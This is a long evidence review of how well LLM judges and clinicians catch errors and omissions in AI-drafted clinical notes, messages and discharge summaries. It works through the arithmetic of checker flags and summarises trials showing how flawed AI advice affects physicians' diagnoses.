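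Eight versions of the judge scored between 79% and 94% when the error was text that had been added or altered, but only between 50% and 63% when a fact was missing. Prompting the judge to check for completeness helped only slightly, as did running it eight times and combining the scores. In practice, a judge has to check a single note without the complete version for comparison, which is harder still. Among the versions that kept false alarms below 10%, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

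An omission leaves no text in the note for the judge to compare with the transcript, so Fox and colleagues started from the transcript instead. One model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another step removes weak items and grades the rest by severity. The judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

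This step-by-step system flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt that told the model to make the same list and check it flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones, once the model was allowed to reason at sufficient length. The single prompt cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the step-by-step system. The step-by-step system names the missing fact, while the single prompt returns only a score.

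Both methods still missed most omissions. They almost always missed an omission when the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when an examination finding was missing from its own section but mentioned in the conclusions. These omissions are less serious because a careful reader may still find the information. The step-by-step system was also worse than an ordinary judge at detecting added or altered text, so a hospital that uses it needs a separate check for hallucinations.

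Performance changed again on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The step-by-step system flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of those in which the earlier audit had not confirmed any errors. Some of those flags were probably correct, because the audit had rejected genuine errors under its strict standard. A hospital would still have to set the threshold using its own notes. The lead author works at Composo, which runs LLM judges of this kind, though the results are not very favorable to them.

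Clinicians can also write the list of facts themselves. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians chose the key facts for each hospital case, and several models voted on whether a summary included them. The vote matched the majority view of seven physicians at least as well as a single expert did. Writing such a list for every patient would take too long, but a hospital could write lists for a set of test cases, or one general list for all discharge letters.

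### Scores on error-detection benchmarks

MEDEC is a standard test set of clinical texts, labelled by physicians, that are either correct or contain one error. Fox and colleagues ran the best of their eight ordinary judges on 300 of these texts. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the correct texts, the judge caught 51.3% of those with an error. They used a GPT model without extended reasoning to match the cost and speed limits of routine checking, so a current model with more time might do better. MEDEC contains no omissions and supplies no record to check the texts against, so it tests only whether a model can recognise a medically wrong statement.

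Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. One task was to find errors in German letters to cancer patients. The models caught between 13% and 90% of the errors that experts had marked as major or critical, depending on the model and its instructions. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, caught the fewest, and a version of Qwen3 caught the most but also raised many false alarms. Under the same instructions, a version of Qwen3 with extended reasoning caught only 62%, though its flags were more often right.

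A judge can agree closely with clinicians on a benchmark and still not be cautious enough. *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution* (Philipp, 2026) raises this concern in a comparison of nine models with ten physicians on 3,800 German test items. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a similar problem in a test of decision support for paediatricians. Judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when they had to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe.

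The benchmarks can contain wrong answers. Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of the answers in their test set, MedCalc-Bench, were incorrect or impossible to calculate from the information given. An earlier language model had helped produce the answers. Marking current models against the original answers understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points.

### Agreement between judges and clinicians

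Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review from May 2026, found 134 studies that used LLM judges in health care. Nearly all relied on written instructions, and only ten trained a model specifically for judging. Li and colleagues summarised agreement with human experts for the studies that reported one of three common measures:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
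|---|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that agree | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance. If *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

This adjustment matters when errors are rare. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an invented example in which a judge misses five unsafe notes out of 100 and raises five false alarms, so it agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes. If 50 notes are unsafe, the judge caught 45 of them, and kappa is 0.8. If only five are unsafe, it missed them all, and kappa is slightly below zero. A hospital should therefore ask how many of the unsafe notes a judge caught.

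The results also depend on how the researchers validated the judge. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In another, Claude Opus 4.6's kappa for checking medical concepts fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. Abou Mrad and colleagues also cite a separate review of 49 studies, in which 13 used no human experts for validation and the rest used a median of three.

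Li and colleagues warn that judges may reward fluent text even when it is inaccurate. They add that a judge from the same family as the model that wrote the draft may share its gaps in knowledge. A hospital can choose a judge from another company, but this may not be enough. In the test of decision support for children's doctors, the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians.

### Replacing an expert panel with a judge

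Pakull and colleagues also examined what would happen if a hospital used a model to choose between two texts. Experts at a German university hospital had compared pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model, on criteria such as organisation and clinical usefulness. The researchers replaced the experts with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model they chose because it matched the experts relatively well. The preferred summary changed in 41.7% of comparisons, though the sample was small (95% confidence interval 26.9% to 58.4%).

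The experts preferred the human summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%, with the rest tied. The judge preferred the human summary in 66.3% and the model's in 33.7%. If it had chosen at random in those proportions, about 41% of its choices would still have differed from the experts'. Its choices in individual comparisons therefore seem to have been almost no use for predicting what the experts would choose. These figures combine several criteria, and the judge did better on some. Its answers differed from the experts' 22.9% of the time on which summary seemed to be written by a human, but 54.3% of the time on clinical usefulness.

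All six models also favoured AI-written text when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries. Swapping the order changed between 17% and 34% of the verdicts, more often in favour of the AI-written summary. A hospital that used one of these models to judge whether AI summaries were as good as its doctors' could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

These results come from one hospital, in German, and from models weaker than the best closed ones, which might agree with the experts more often. But hospitals that cannot send patient data to an outside company may have to use open-weight models, and would need to repeat the comparison with their own clinicians.

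### The arithmetic of flags

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, a prevalence of 5%. This is close to the share of drafts with a potentially serious error in the Davis pilot of AI scribes. Suppose also that a checker flags 80% of the drafts with an error (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the error-free drafts unflagged (its specificity).

| | Contains an error | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
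| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flags, 40 are right, so the positive predictive value is about 30%. The other 95 are false alarms. The negative predictive value, or the share of unflagged drafts that are sound, is 855 out of 865, or 98.8%. This figure is high largely because 95% of the drafts were sound before anyone ran the checker, and ten errors still pass unflagged.

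When errors are rarer, a larger share of the checker's flags are wrong. If only ten of the 1,000 drafts contained an error, the same checker would flag eight of those ten and 99 sound drafts, so about 7% of its flags would be right. Improving the model that writes the drafts therefore makes the checker's flags less reliable, even if the checker stays the same.

The checkers that Fox and colleagues tested were less sensitive than the one in this example. The next table applies their measured rates to the same 1,000 drafts, assuming all 50 errors are of the type tested.

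| Checker and type of error | Errors flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right | Errors not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, wrong statements (MEDEC) | 26 | 95 | 21% | 24 |
| Ordinary judge, omissions | 4 | 62 | 6% | 46 |
| Single prompt that lists facts, omissions | 18 | 59 | 24% | 32 |
| Step-by-step fact list, omissions | 12 | 26 | 32% | 38 |

The step-by-step system's flags are right about as often as those in the first example, but it misses nearly four times as many errors. A clinician who saw only the flags would struggle to tell the two checkers apart.

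### Whether flags focus attention or weaken it

A flag could show a busy clinician where to look. In the first example, a flagged draft is about 25 times as likely to contain an error as an unflagged one, so it makes sense to spend more time on it. But leaving a draft unflagged also suggests that it is fine, and automation bias could lead the clinician to accept it.

Which effect matters more depends partly on the checker's sensitivity. Suppose a clinician working without software would find half of the 50 errors, or 25. With the first checker, the clinician reads the flagged drafts closely and finds 90% of the errors in them, or 36. That is more than before, even if the clinician ignores every unflagged draft. With the step-by-step check for omissions, the same clinician would find about 11 errors in the flagged drafts. If the clinician ignored the rest, the total would be less than half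 of what it was without software. If the clinician read the unflagged drafts as carefully as before, the total would rise to about 30.

More generally, let *s* be the checker's sensitivity, and let *f* and *u* be the shares of errors that the clinician finds in flagged and unflagged drafts. The clinician then finds a share *sf* + (1 − *s*)*u* of all errors. The checker helps only if this share is larger than the clinician would find without it. False alarms can reduce *f*, because a clinician who has dismissed seven of them may dismiss the eighth flag too quickly. In the first example, a clinician who ignored unflagged drafts would have to find at least 62.5% of the errors in flagged ones to match the share found without the checker.

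These figures for the clinician are invented. Chung, Fox, Pakull and their colleagues measured how well the software's verdicts matched a reference, but not how clinicians read flagged drafts. An experiment could settle that question by planting errors in drafts and showing the flags to a random half of the clinicians.

Until then, hospitals can design flags to limit the risk. A flag such as "Check whether the note records an allergy to clindamycin" is quicker to resolve than a low score. On commercial notes with a confirmed omission, about three-quarters of the step-by-step system's flags identified the fact that the earlier audit had found missing. The software could also show its flags only after the clinician has read the draft, though this would save less time. If a checker looks only for unsupported statements, the screen should show that the checker has not looked for omissions.

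Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of unflagged outputs, without knowing the judge's verdict, because a judge cannot flag errors it does not detect. In the first example, a random sample of 100 unflagged drafts would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of the ten errors the checker missed.

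## How many errors clinicians catch in AI-written drafts and notes

How much a checker helps depends on how many errors clinicians would have caught without it. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, measured this for replies to patients. The study is small, but it is one of the few to count the errors that doctors let through.

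### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

The researchers recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a simulated inbox, each physician handled 18 patient messages that came with AI draft replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

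- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to a message describing a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

The 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the four errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five noticed the ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four errors, and the other 19 caught only about 30% on average.

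Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. Those replies would appear in an audit log as reviewed and changed.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Only one physician had caught every error, so at least 17 of the 18 who trusted the AI had just sent a patient a reply containing an error.

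These figures are rough because the study had only 20 participants. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could be from about 43% to 82% (at 95% confidence). The four errors are an even smaller sample of the possible errors in a draft, and a different four could have given a very different miss rate.

It is also hard to say whether the miss rate would be higher or lower in a clinic. The physicians did not know these patients, and their mistakes could not harm anyone, so they may have missed more errors than they would in practice. But 22% of the drafts contained a significant error, compared with about 5% of the graded notes in the Davis pilot of AI scribes, and people may check less carefully when they see fewer errors.

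The study had no group that answered the same messages without drafts, and some physicians might have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug on their own. So the results show that review was a weak safeguard, but they don't show how many of the mistakes came from the drafts.

Editing an AI draft can produce a better answer than the doctor or the model would write alone. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulation in which 13 retina specialists judged answers to 21 questions. The answers experts wrote with the help of GPT-4 scored best for quality, and the experts reported saving time. But a high average score does not show that the experts would have caught a dangerous draft.

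### Message drafts in live use

In clinics, doctors and nurses don't use most of the drafts. Hu and colleagues found 23 studies of AI-drafted replies, all American, seven of them in live record systems. Average use in the pilots was at most 20%. "Use" usually meant clicking a button to start from the draft instead of a blank reply, so it includes drafts that clinicians then rewrote. In one pilot, use was 17.5% at first and 35.8% at a later follow-up that also included nurses. In New York, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of drafts between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025).

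In the pilot where clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, they sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. If the 2.6% is a share of all drafts, clinicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used almost as the model wrote them. That is well below the share in the simulation, where the physicians may have felt they were expected to work from the drafts.

When clinicians use few of the AI-written drafts, fewer errors reach patients, even if nobody reads the drafts carefully. If 50 of 1,000 drafts contain an error and clinicians pick 175 to use without regard to quality, about nine of those will contain an error. This protection weakens as the drafts improve and clinicians use more of them.

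Clinicians have good reasons to discard drafts. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025), two physicians assessed 201 drafts that GPT-3.5 wrote for primary care doctors at Ohio State University. They found problems with how 44.3% of the drafts delivered information. Among the drafts with this problem that replied to general messages, the most common fault was not addressing what the patient needed to know, and about a fifth were wrong. The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because GPT-3.5 is now very old and the team chose the messages for variety.

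Those drafts came from a pilot with six clinicians. Two left early for lack of enthusiasm, and the other four all voted against adopting the tool. They said that reviewing and editing the drafts increased their cognitive burden, and that existing features of the record system could do much the same job.

A larger analysis from Dartmouth also suggests that editing takes a lot of work. In that study, the best models would have saved clinicians about a quarter of their edits. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the researchers presented the analysis at a 2026 computational linguistics conference and that it covered more than 146,000 conversations. That total is a little misleading, because Seegmiller and colleagues used about 144,000 of the conversations as training data and tested the models on 700 messages.

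Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best commercial model they tested. On 100 partly synthetic messages, its drafts contained 43% of what the clinician wanted to say, compared with 25% for another clinician's reply. But only 20% of the draft text was worth keeping. A clinician would have to delete four-fifths of the draft and then write more than half of the reply.

Timothy Burdick, a physician on the research team, told Today's Hospitalist that editing 75% of a message may take more time and energy than writing it from scratch. The study compared texts but did not time anyone or count how many of the deleted sentences were wrong.

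### Discharge summaries

Discharge summaries are longer than messages and draw on more of the record, so reviewers have more to check. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared physician-written and AI-generated summaries for 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. Twenty-two attending physicians assessed the summaries without knowing who had written them.

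Reviewers rated the overall quality of the model's summaries 3.67 out of 5 and that of the physicians' summaries 3.77, a difference that could be due to chance, and they did not clearly prefer either. But the model's summaries contained an average of 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 in the physicians'. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, attribute the additional errors largely to omissions. The reviewers found the model's summaries less comprehensive but more concise and coherent. A busy doctor who judges a draft by how well it reads could easily approve one with more errors.

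Most of the errors were minor. On a harm scale from 0 to 7, the model's summaries averaged 0.84 and the physicians' 0.36. Six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' could have caused permanent harm or worse.

The study compared finished summaries with unreviewed drafts, so it did not measure how many of the model's errors a physician would have fixed. Reviewers would have to catch about 37% of the errors in the AI drafts to reduce them from 2.91 per summary to the 1.82 in physicians' own summaries. The physicians in the message simulation caught about a third. If reviewers of discharge summaries did as well, 1.94 errors per summary would remain, making the final versions roughly as accurate as the ones physicians write now. This is a rough comparison between two different tasks, but it shows that even mediocre review might be enough, since physicians' own summaries also contain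 errors.

The drafts came from GPT-4 Turbo. Newer models still leave out more than physicians do, according to *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, which compared ward round records for patients with acute poisoning:

| Average errors per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
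| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Total | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |

The models made up information about as often as the physicians did, but omitted more than twice as much. Hallucinations were the rarest kind of error, so reviewers who mainly look for them may miss more common ones.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found a similar pattern in 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. Eight clinicians, who weren't told which summaries were AI-written, rated the AI's as less complete than the physicians' but similarly correct. Both reviewers of a summary trusted it in 95.5% of cases when a physician had written it and in 85.3% when AI had. The clinicians therefore noticed something wrong with a fair number of the AI summaries, although they had been asked to look for problems and weren't under the time pressure of seeing patients.

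### Corrections to scribe notes

Clinicians correct clinical facts in the notes that ambient scribes draft. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They grouped the changes into 713 edits, of which 40.0% involved tests, procedures and orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medications and 25.9% diagnoses. These percentages overlap because some edits involved more than one kind of content.

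Some of the edits could affect care. One clinician changed a hospital admission in the patient's history to an emergency department visit. Others corrected drug names, doses or the side of the body. Clinicians also toned down claims that were too certain, for example changing "due to" to "likely due to". One draft gave a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle and skin disease, which the clinician changed to a suspected drug reaction after a negative blood test.

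These are the errors that clinicians caught, and there is no count of the ones they missed. Guo and colleagues selected only notes that clinicians had edited, and did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct.

In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), the same team (Guo and colleagues) asked 30 clinicians why they edit the drafts. Protecting the accuracy of the record was mentioned by 17, while 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements and 26 wanted the note to look more professional or be quicker to read. The accuracy problems could be serious. One draft attributed a spouse's organ transplant to the patient, and another included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy because a nurse had come into the room to ask about it.

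Clinicians edit for many reasons, so they may change a lot of text that contains no errors. In the Davis pilot, ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes, compared with 8.3% for family doctors. Yet Taylor and colleagues found that the specialists reported no quality concerns in any of the 26 notes they graded. The specialists were apparently rewriting text they considered safe. Individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average. The physician at 1.9% may have had excellent drafts or may have barely read them, and finding out would require checking the signed notes.

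Physicians also disagree about how much editing AI-written notes need. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) collected comments from 279 physicians. Some said the notes needed minimal editing, while others called extensive editing a burden.

Even a clinician who remembers the visit well would miss some errors made by AI scribes. In Fox and colleagues' audit of three scribes, a clinician mentioned a treatment during a consultation and then explicitly retracted it, but two of the scribes recorded it as given. A clinician skimming the note that evening would recognise the treatment from the conversation and might not remember retracting it.

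The best evidence that review can work for notes is still from *For the record*, which reports that errors in speech-recognition notes fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after review. If these percentages are shares of the same notes, errors remained in only about 12% of the notes that had them. That is far lower than the 66.6% miss rate for messages, though misheard words are often easier to spot.

### How many errors reach patients

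Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 drafts contain an error. If clinicians miss 66.6% of these errors, as in the message simulation, they correct about 17, and about 33 reach patients.

If the checker flags 40 of the 50 errors and clinicians fix all 40, ten errors remain in unflagged drafts. Clinicians would miss about seven of those ten if they read the drafts as carefully as the physicians in the simulation did, and all ten would reach patients if they stopped reading unflagged drafts.

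This calculation makes several assumptions:

- Each faulty draft has one error, and clinicians use every draft.
- The miss rate from 20 physicians reading messages applies to other clinicians and other kinds of text.
- The errors that the checker misses are no harder for people to spot than the others.
- Clinicians fix every flagged error correctly, despite 95 false alarms, and add no new ones.

The third assumption is probably too optimistic, since software and people both have trouble detecting omissions. The fourth is also optimistic. If clinicians fixed only 90% of the flagged errors, another four would reach patients, making the total 11 to 14.

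The checker in this example is also better than the ones researchers have tested on omissions. The next table repeats the calculation with two of the measured detection rates, assuming that all 50 errors are omissions and that clinicians fix everything the software flags.

| Checker | Errors flagged | Errors that reach patients if clinicians read unflagged drafts as in the simulation | Errors that reach patients if nobody reads unflagged drafts |
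|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33 | 50 |
| Example checker | 40 | 7 | 10 |
| Single prompt that lists facts | 18 | 21 | 32 |
| Step-by-step fact list | 12 | 25 | 38 |

If clinicians using the step-by-step checker stopped reading unflagged drafts, 38 errors would get through, compared with 33 with no software, and patients would be worse off. In general, if clinicians miss a share *m* of errors on their own and would read only flagged drafts, the software helps only if it flags more than 1 − *m* of the errors. If they miss two-thirds, it must flag more than a third.

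The better clinicians are at catching errors, the harder it is for checking software to improve on their review. If they missed only 12% of errors, as the speech-recognition figures suggest, six of the 50 would reach patients without any software. If they relied completely on the example checker, ten would get through, four more than without it. A hospital therefore needs to know its own clinicians' miss rate before it lets them skip unflagged drafts.

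### Why reviewers miss errors

Omissions are hard to spot because they leave no false sentence to question. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI at Columbia University's nursing school, said in an interview with Federal Practitioner, carried by The Hospitalist, that models also "fill gaps with plausible-sounding language", which can mask omissions. The draft about stomach viruses, for example, was a complete answer to a less serious problem than the one the child had.

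A scribe also cannot record what nobody says aloud. If a doctor notices a swollen ankle but does not mention it, the draft will leave it out, and checking the draft against a transcript will not reveal the gap. Only the doctor can add the missing detail, provided they still remember it.

It is unclear what share of AI scribe errors are omissions. Fox and colleagues put it at 23.1%, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits, and argue that differences in how researchers count errors could explain the gap. A hospital that plans its review around one of these figures could easily prepare for the wrong mix of errors.

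But omissions cannot explain every missed error in the message simulation. At least 13 of 20 physicians sent the misspelled drug name even though it was on the screen. The researchers suggest several reasons, including automation bias, fatigue, and a tendency to stop considering other diagnoses once the AI has offered a plausible one. The study did not test these explanations against each other.

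Time pressure makes all of this worse, and long drafts add to that pressure. In the review by Hu and colleagues, every study that compared lengths found AI replies considerably longer than human ones, and in one study they were about three times as long. Clinicians may respond by reading only some of the text closely. Users in the Romanian survey by Stoiacovici and colleagues said they checked about 70% of outputs line by line.

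Rare errors are a further problem, because careful reading then almost never seems to find anything. Suppose a careful check takes one minute per draft and catches a third of errors. When 22% of drafts are faulty, as in the simulation, a reviewer catches an error about every 14 minutes. At 5%, catching one takes an hour, and at 1% it takes five hours. Most of that time goes to reading drafts that have no errors, so a clinician with a full waiting room will be tempted to skim.

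Biro and colleagues suspected that the physicians in their study had become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. To test this, researchers would have to vary the share of faulty drafts and see whether the miss rate changed. If physicians do miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, improving the model will prevent fewer injuries than its lower error rate suggests. A better model could still be worth having. If it halved the number of faulty drafts from 50 to 25 while the miss rate rose from 67% to 80%, the number of errors reaching patients would fall from about 33 to 20.

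### Changes to the drafts and the review screen

Most of the changes hospitals have tested are to the drafts themselves. In New York, refining the model's instructions raised use of the drafts from 12% to 20%. In another pilot, new instructions reduced "thumbs down" ratings but did not change how often clinicians used the drafts. These results measure how much clinicians like the drafts. Greater use could even let more errors reach patients if clinicians check the drafts less carefully as they come to like them more.

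Making the model less likely to omit things is more promising. Seegmiller and colleagues gave small models a brief explanation of eight themes that clinicians cover in their replies, such as questions about symptoms and advice on what to do if things get worse. The share of drafts with questions about symptoms rose from 2% to 26%, and further training raised it to 29%, compared with 36% for clinicians. Some of these may have been the wrong questions. But any question about the nauseous patient's symptoms at least invites a reply, which gives the clinician another chance to think of pregnancy.

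The g-AMIE trial comes closest to a test of a review screen. Supervising physicians saw the transcript, note and message on one screen and often edited the notes. Many of the edits shortened the text or removed the reasons for the possible diagnoses. An independent panel compared edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in quality-of-care measures, according to *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. The paper cautions that doctors' usual ways of judging a note, such as favouring brevity, may no longer be valid for notes written by AI. The trial did not compare this screen with any other, so it cannot show whether a different layout would have led to better edits.

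Other ideas are still proposals. Guo and colleagues recommend replacing the general instruction to "review the draft" with a fixed routine that starts with the riskiest details, such as drug names and doses, test details, patient identifiers and the certainty of diagnoses. This is sensible and easy to adopt, and it would probably have helped with the misspelled drug, but it would not have helped with the ketoacidosis because every item on the list concerns something already in the draft. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest showing clinicians a prompt about a theme instead of finished text. For the nausea message, the screen might show "consider asking about other symptoms" and leave the clinician to write the question. That might avoid anchoring the clinician on a wrong answer, but it would save less typing.

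A hospital could test any of these changes by planting errors, including omissions, in some drafts. It should leave most drafts free of errors so that the task resembles ordinary work.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts save about 20 seconds per message, but that the effort of reviewing them may offset this saving. Over 1,000 messages, the saving would be about five and a half hours, while one extra minute of careful reading per draft would take nearly 17 hours.

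Unused drafts also take time. If clinicians use one draft in five and save 20 seconds each time, spending five seconds on each of the other four cancels the saving. In New York, the software wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. Turning it off for messages unlikely to need an answer would be an easy improvement.

Hu and colleagues found no strong evidence that the drafts save time. Two live studies found no significant change in how long clinicians took to reply, and in one of them clinicians spent longer reading. Clinicians still reported less mental effort and less exhaustion. That may justify offering the drafts, but some of the relief could come from thinking less about each message, which could lead a doctor to miss a problem such as a blood clot.

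Scribes leave only slightly more room, since the better of the two in the randomised trial saved perhaps 80 seconds per note.

AI drafts seem more worthwhile for discharge summaries, which take 15 to 30 minutes each to write, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. A physician could spend ten minutes checking a draft against the record and still save time, provided the draft did not need rewriting. Stanford's tool may also make the checking easier. From August 2025, it emailed 11 physicians a new draft for each of their patients every morning, so they could correct mistakes during the stay, while they still remembered the case and could ask the patient.

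## What wrong advice does to clinicians' diagnoses

Clinicians can overlook an error in a suggested diagnosis, as they can in a drafted letter, but a wrong suggestion can also lead them to abandon a correct diagnosis. To measure this effect, researchers need to give similar clinicians the same cases, some with good advice and some with bad, and compare the results.

### A trial with planted errors

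Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and published it in NEJM AI in 2026. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, alongside the usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

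Three other physicians, who did not know which advice anyone had received, scored each answer on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

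These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because half the advice in the flawed set was sound. If the whole loss fell on the three faulty cases, it was about 28 points per case. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

Both groups diagnosed the same cases, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. That explanation is harder to rule out in studies without planted errors. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a decision support system were right 62.5% of the time when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. But autism that is hard for software to recognise may also be hard for a clinician to diagnose.

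The 20 hours of training did not make the physicians immune to bad advice, but it may have helped. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so we can't tell how much bad advice would have worsened untrained physicians' diagnoses. On this evidence, a hospital should not count a course as a safeguard, but it has no reason to cancel one either.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than with none. If correct advice raises an unaided physician's score by *g* points, and wrong advice leaves it 28 points lower than correct advice would, the AI changes the average score by *g* − 28*e*, where *e* is the share of advice that is wrong. With half of the advice wrong, as in the trial, the AI would lower the average score only if *g* were below 14. If *g* were 7, it would lower the average score once more than a quarter of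 its advice was wrong.

An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include a group without AI, and it suggests that the gain from AI can be large. LUMS, the team's university in Lahore, reports that among 58 physicians with the same amount of training, those with GPT-4o averaged 71% and those with conventional online resources averaged 43%. Physicians with unaltered AI advice scored much higher in the later trial than in this one, so the cases or the marking probably differed, and the two sets of scores may not be comparable. If they are, the 28-point gain would mean that even physicians given a wrong recommendation did no worse than they would have without AI.

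The team has since tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and coloured traffic light based on the average of three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

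This is good evidence that automated flags can help clinicians decide whether to accept advice, which studies of software that checks notes have not shown. Physicians saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, so it is unclear which made the difference. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and if errors had been rarer, a larger share of the warnings would have been false alarms.

### Trials where advice helped or left no trace

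In most simulations, clinicians get whatever mixture of good and bad advice the model produces, with no errors planted. On average, they seem to do slightly better with this advice than without it. Wang and colleagues found ten eligible studies comparing clinicians with and without a language model, but could combine only two that used overall scores for diagnosis and management. In those two, using the model raised scores by 4.88 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 9.12).

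A hospital cannot expect the same gain from its own tool. The prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. It is this wide partly because there were only two studies. Time savings were also uncertain. Across three studies, clinicians using the model took 0.4 minutes longer on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

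*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a more recent trial in which an AI assistant helped doctors overall even though some of its advice was wrong. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In randomly selected consultations, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. These included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The doctor's first diagnosis was correct 57.0% of the time with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

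The assistant also ran in the background of the other consultations, where the doctors could not see its suggestions, so the researchers could count how often a doctor independently reached the same wrong diagnosis. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. The advice can therefore account for only about 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance. Attributing every shared error to automation bias would have overstated the problem about threefold.

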